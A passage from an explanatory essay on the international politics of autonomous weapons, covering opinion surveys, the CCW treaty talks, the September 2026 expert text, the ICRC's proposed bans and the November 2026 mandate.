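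Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, from whom the military will choose its future generals and admirals. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes them as often sceptical of working alongside AI-enhanced weapons, and says their willingness depends on technical performance, the type of operation and the degree of oversight. But Lushenko warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers can approve of using such weapons without trusting them.

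### Does conditional opposition amount to a taboo?

If the public had a taboo against autonomous weapons, most people would refuse them even when they were expected to produce a better result. There is some evidence of such a taboo. Nearly nine in ten people in the Nigerian scenario wanted a human to choose the target when the two drones were equally accurate, so the aversion is more than a fear of mistakes. *Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) also found that moral conviction is common among Americans, though some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially whether the weapons protect civilians.

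But a modest gain in accuracy was enough to win over a majority. Most people therefore seem to have a strong preference for human control that they will give up for a good enough reason. The drone experiment suggests that a minority, perhaps a third of Americans, may hold something closer to a taboo.

Public willingness to use a weapon in some circumstances doesn't rule out a taboo among leaders. In a 2013 experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans became much more willing to back a nuclear strike when it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one, yet no president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945. Opinion polls cannot replace the record of leaders' private discussions that Nina Tannenwald relied on.

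Public opinion alone is therefore a weak barrier to weapons that select and attack people. It makes such weapons politically harder to field, and it helps explain why officials keep promising that a human will decide. But a government that persuaded voters its drones hit fewer civilians than its pilots did could probably win over most of those who now object. Most of the data behind that claim would come from the government itself.

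## The United Nations talks on a treaty

A treaty would constrain governments more than public opinion does, because a government that changed its mind would have to withdraw openly, as five European governments did from the Mine Ban Treaty. Thirteen years of talks have not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to continue developing an "instrument" at meetings in 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

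The parties first agreed to discuss the subject in 2013. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the 2021 review conference most countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference instead gave the group ten days in 2022 to discuss "possible measures". In 2023 the parties gave the group the firmer task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings on this over three years, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands.

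### The consensus rule

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a text passes only if none of the 128 parties objects. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 76 countries had said by September 2026 that they were ready to negotiate binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the convention. Those 70 parties would have been enough to win a simple majority vote.

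The rule also gives a minority power over individual words, since any delegation can threaten to reject a whole document over one phrase. Near the end of the September meeting, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions to a draft that most countries there supported. Washington formally asked at least six governments for their backing, according to diplomats cited in Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026).

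But the rule also keeps the countries that build these weapons in the talks, and any text adopted has their consent. South Korea and India both gave the presence of the major military powers as a reason to keep the talks in the CCW.

### What the experts agreed in September

The group finished its text in the early hours of 5 September. Its key phrase is "control and human judgment". According to an unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the text requires these "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". The text therefore treats control as a means of obeying the laws of war. Campaigners want meaningful human control to be a separate requirement, which a weapon could fail even if its attacks were otherwise lawful.

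The phrase could also allow weapons that nobody supervises. Italy said people could exercise this control and judgment "directly or indirectly". Before the group adopted the text, Turkey said the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control", according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, as under American policy, setting a drone's limits before launch could count as control, provided the attack was otherwise lawful.

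Earlier drafts went further than the September text, as the table shows. It draws on the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the ICRC's comments and Human Rights Watch's account of the final changes.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Making and stockpiling | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph deleted |
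| Permitted targets | Only objects that are military by nature | No such limit |
| How the weapon works | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
| Law that applies | All international law | The laws of war |
| Ethics | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch explained the first deletion. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter for possible future negotiations.

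Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours" (The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). The remaining text mostly restates existing law. Its main achievement is a shared description of an autonomous weapon, which negotiators need before they can ban or restrict one. The United States also singled out the description for praise.

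### The ICRC's two bans

The September text would not stop an army from fielding a drone that seeks out and attacks soldiers, as long as the army maintained that it could use the drone lawfully. The ICRC wants a binding treaty with two bans and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit. A weapon that kept changing its own targeting rules after launch would be a clear example.

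The other ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to forbid developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not avoid it by buying an automatic gun for use against drones and then letting it fire at infantry.

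Besides the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC warns that if armies acquire such weapons, police forces may start using them too, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. The September text would not address police use, because it covers only the laws of war.

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for the remaining weapons to be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature. It also wants limits on where, for how long and on what scale armies use them, and wants people to supervise them and be able to switch them off. The table shows how the proposal would apply to weapons described in earlier sections.

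| Weapon | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, against missiles | Allowed, with a supervising crew and limits on use |
| Merops and other interceptors, against military drones | Allowed, with similar limits |
| Brimstone, if it selects its own targets | Allowed against tanks, but not against civilian trucks that soldiers have taken over |
| Harpy | Radars are permitted targets, but nobody can call it off after launch |
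| South Korea's border gun, if it has an automatic mode | Banned from firing at people on its own |
| V2U, if it selects people | Banned |
| POM-3 | Banned, if the treaty covers mines |

The ban on targeting people would therefore affect very few of the weapons that major militaries openly field, apart from mines. Even ordinary mines might fall outside it, because the description agreed in September covers only weapons that can identify and select a target. The POM-3 mine is harder to exclude because it has a sensor that detects footsteps.

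It is less clear what the ban on unpredictable weapons would cover. Unlike the fixed rules in Phalanx, software that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures is hard to explain, even for the people who made it. A strict treaty might ban a drone with such software even if it attacked only tanks, while a looser one might allow the drone if it did well in tests. The word "explainable", deleted in September, could have decided which of these drones were legal.

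### The October vote and the rival proposals

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

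The total has hardly changed since the committee's first such vote in 2023, which the United Nations recorded as 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions. But the 2023 resolution was mainly a request for a report on governments' views, so a similar number of countries has now backed a more demanding text. The opposition has also changed. The United States neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained, while India voted against it but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

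The vote does not bind the CCW. In New York, 163 countries voted yes, though only 76 had said in September that they were ready to negotiate. The difference may be partly because supporting negotiations in a resolution is easier than committing to start them.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November conference launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC wanted those negotiations to take place in 2027.

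The United States proposed five more years of work by the expert group, leading to a nonbinding text. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which relayed a Newsweek report, the United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that governments can adopt nonbinding rules sooner and update them more easily as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or to cause excessive injuries, the CCW's usual grounds for restricting a weapon.

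The claim about speed is hard to accept from a government that was asking for five years. Washington had also just turned down a voluntary declaration, *Pathways to Action*, at a February 2026 summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, by Hiebert, reports that China, Israel and Russia refused along with the United States. Heise's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the declaration advised militaries, among other things, to document decisions when using automated weapons, so that investigators could establish who was accountable. The United States had signed the previous summit's declaration in 2024, and it accepted the nonbinding text in Geneva in September 2026. It still accepts some voluntary rules, but its support for them has become less dependable.

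Russia still opposes any new restrictions. It told the September preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and that the expert group should continue as a place for discussion.

Britain asked the same meeting for a mandate that could "command broad support" but did not say whether the result should be binding. This position leaves its policy of context-appropriate human involvement unchanged.

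France said the new mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work with others on something less than that. During the November conference it sought support for a mix of binding and nonbinding rules, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which was written before the final agreement. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports, citing NPR, that Germany and France were among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

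China welcomed the September text and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which committed it to very little. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Its abstention in October fits that description, since China says it favours a ban but did not vote for negotiations that might produce one.

### Five days in November

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled the same morning. Russia objected to the usual participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and demanded that they speak only at the end. No other country supported the demand, but under the consensus rule Russia alone could block the agenda. Delegates therefore carried on in informal closed meetings. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.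 On Thursday Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to these weapons.

The delegates reached agreement early on Saturday 21 November, after a night of negotiation. According to Anews, the expert group is to develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry called this a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument".

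The most contested word was "negotiate". Some delegations would not accept it, so the conference settled on "develop", its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak. Agreeing to negotiate a treaty would have meant accepting that there should be one. Under "develop", diplomats will still argue over the wording of a draft, but their governments can say they have promised nothing.

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement". The mandate falls roughly midway between the two main proposals. The seven countries did not get treaty negotiations, and the United States got neither the five years it wanted nor a guarantee that the text would be nonbinding. The group discussed measures in 2022 and elements of an instrument from 2024, and has moved on to drafting the instrument.

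The consensus rule still applies, so either the United States or Russia can block a binding protocol when the two years are up. Unless policy in Washington or Moscow changes, one of them probably will. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the outstanding issues would not settle them.

### A treaty without the main powers

Supporters of a treaty could start negotiations without consensus. Article 8 of the CCW allows a majority of its parties to call a conference on a new protocol, and Panama suggested exploring this route in September, citing a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. The 70 parties that favour negotiations would be enough to call a conference, though it might still need consensus to adopt anything. Countries could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, or open talks through the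 General Assembly by majority vote, as they did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

In 2021, Human Rights Watch was already calling for an independent process to negotiate a treaty. Supporters hope such a treaty would make autonomous weapons shameful even for countries that refused to join, as the mine treaty seemed to do for landmines in the United States for a time.

Opponents appear to take the possibility seriously. India told the September meeting that countries should avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies". Washington lobbied at least six governments over a nonbinding text, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought such texts made no difference.

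Critics argue that such a treaty would bind only countries that do not build the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. South Korea argued that rules on autonomous weapons will work only if all the major states take part, and even South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them out of the CCW. Hiebert quotes Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, as writing in February that the talks risked becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

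A treaty without the major powers would be weaker, but it could still restrict these weapons because many other countries make drones and their parts. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden all have companies working on drones or the software that guides them. If these countries joined a treaty that also forbade helping others, as the Mine Ban Treaty does, their companies could not supply parts for banned weapons, and their armies would have to avoid assisting in the use of such weapons when fighting alongside American forces. Major powers also sometimes join later. The Arms Trade Treaty failed to win consensus in 2013, so the General Assembly adopted it by vote, and China joined in 2020. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Russia did neither.

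The countries where a ban would matter most, though, probably would not join. The five that left the mine treaty are unlikely to give up another weapon that Russia keeps, and Ukraine would have even more reason to stay out. An outside treaty would probably make it politically harder for democracies far from the front to field weapons that select and attack people, but it would probably do little to restrain Russia. A protocol that Russia and the United States accepted would cover the armies most likely to use such weapons, but judging by what the two countries removed in September, it would ban little that they might want.

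Hiebert suggests that middle powers draw up their own code now and preserve it until the major powers see its value. That would keep strong rules available, but waiting also gives militaries time to adopt the weapons. If a major military comes to rely on human-hunting drones before the end of 2028, negotiators will find them much harder to ban than blinding lasers were.
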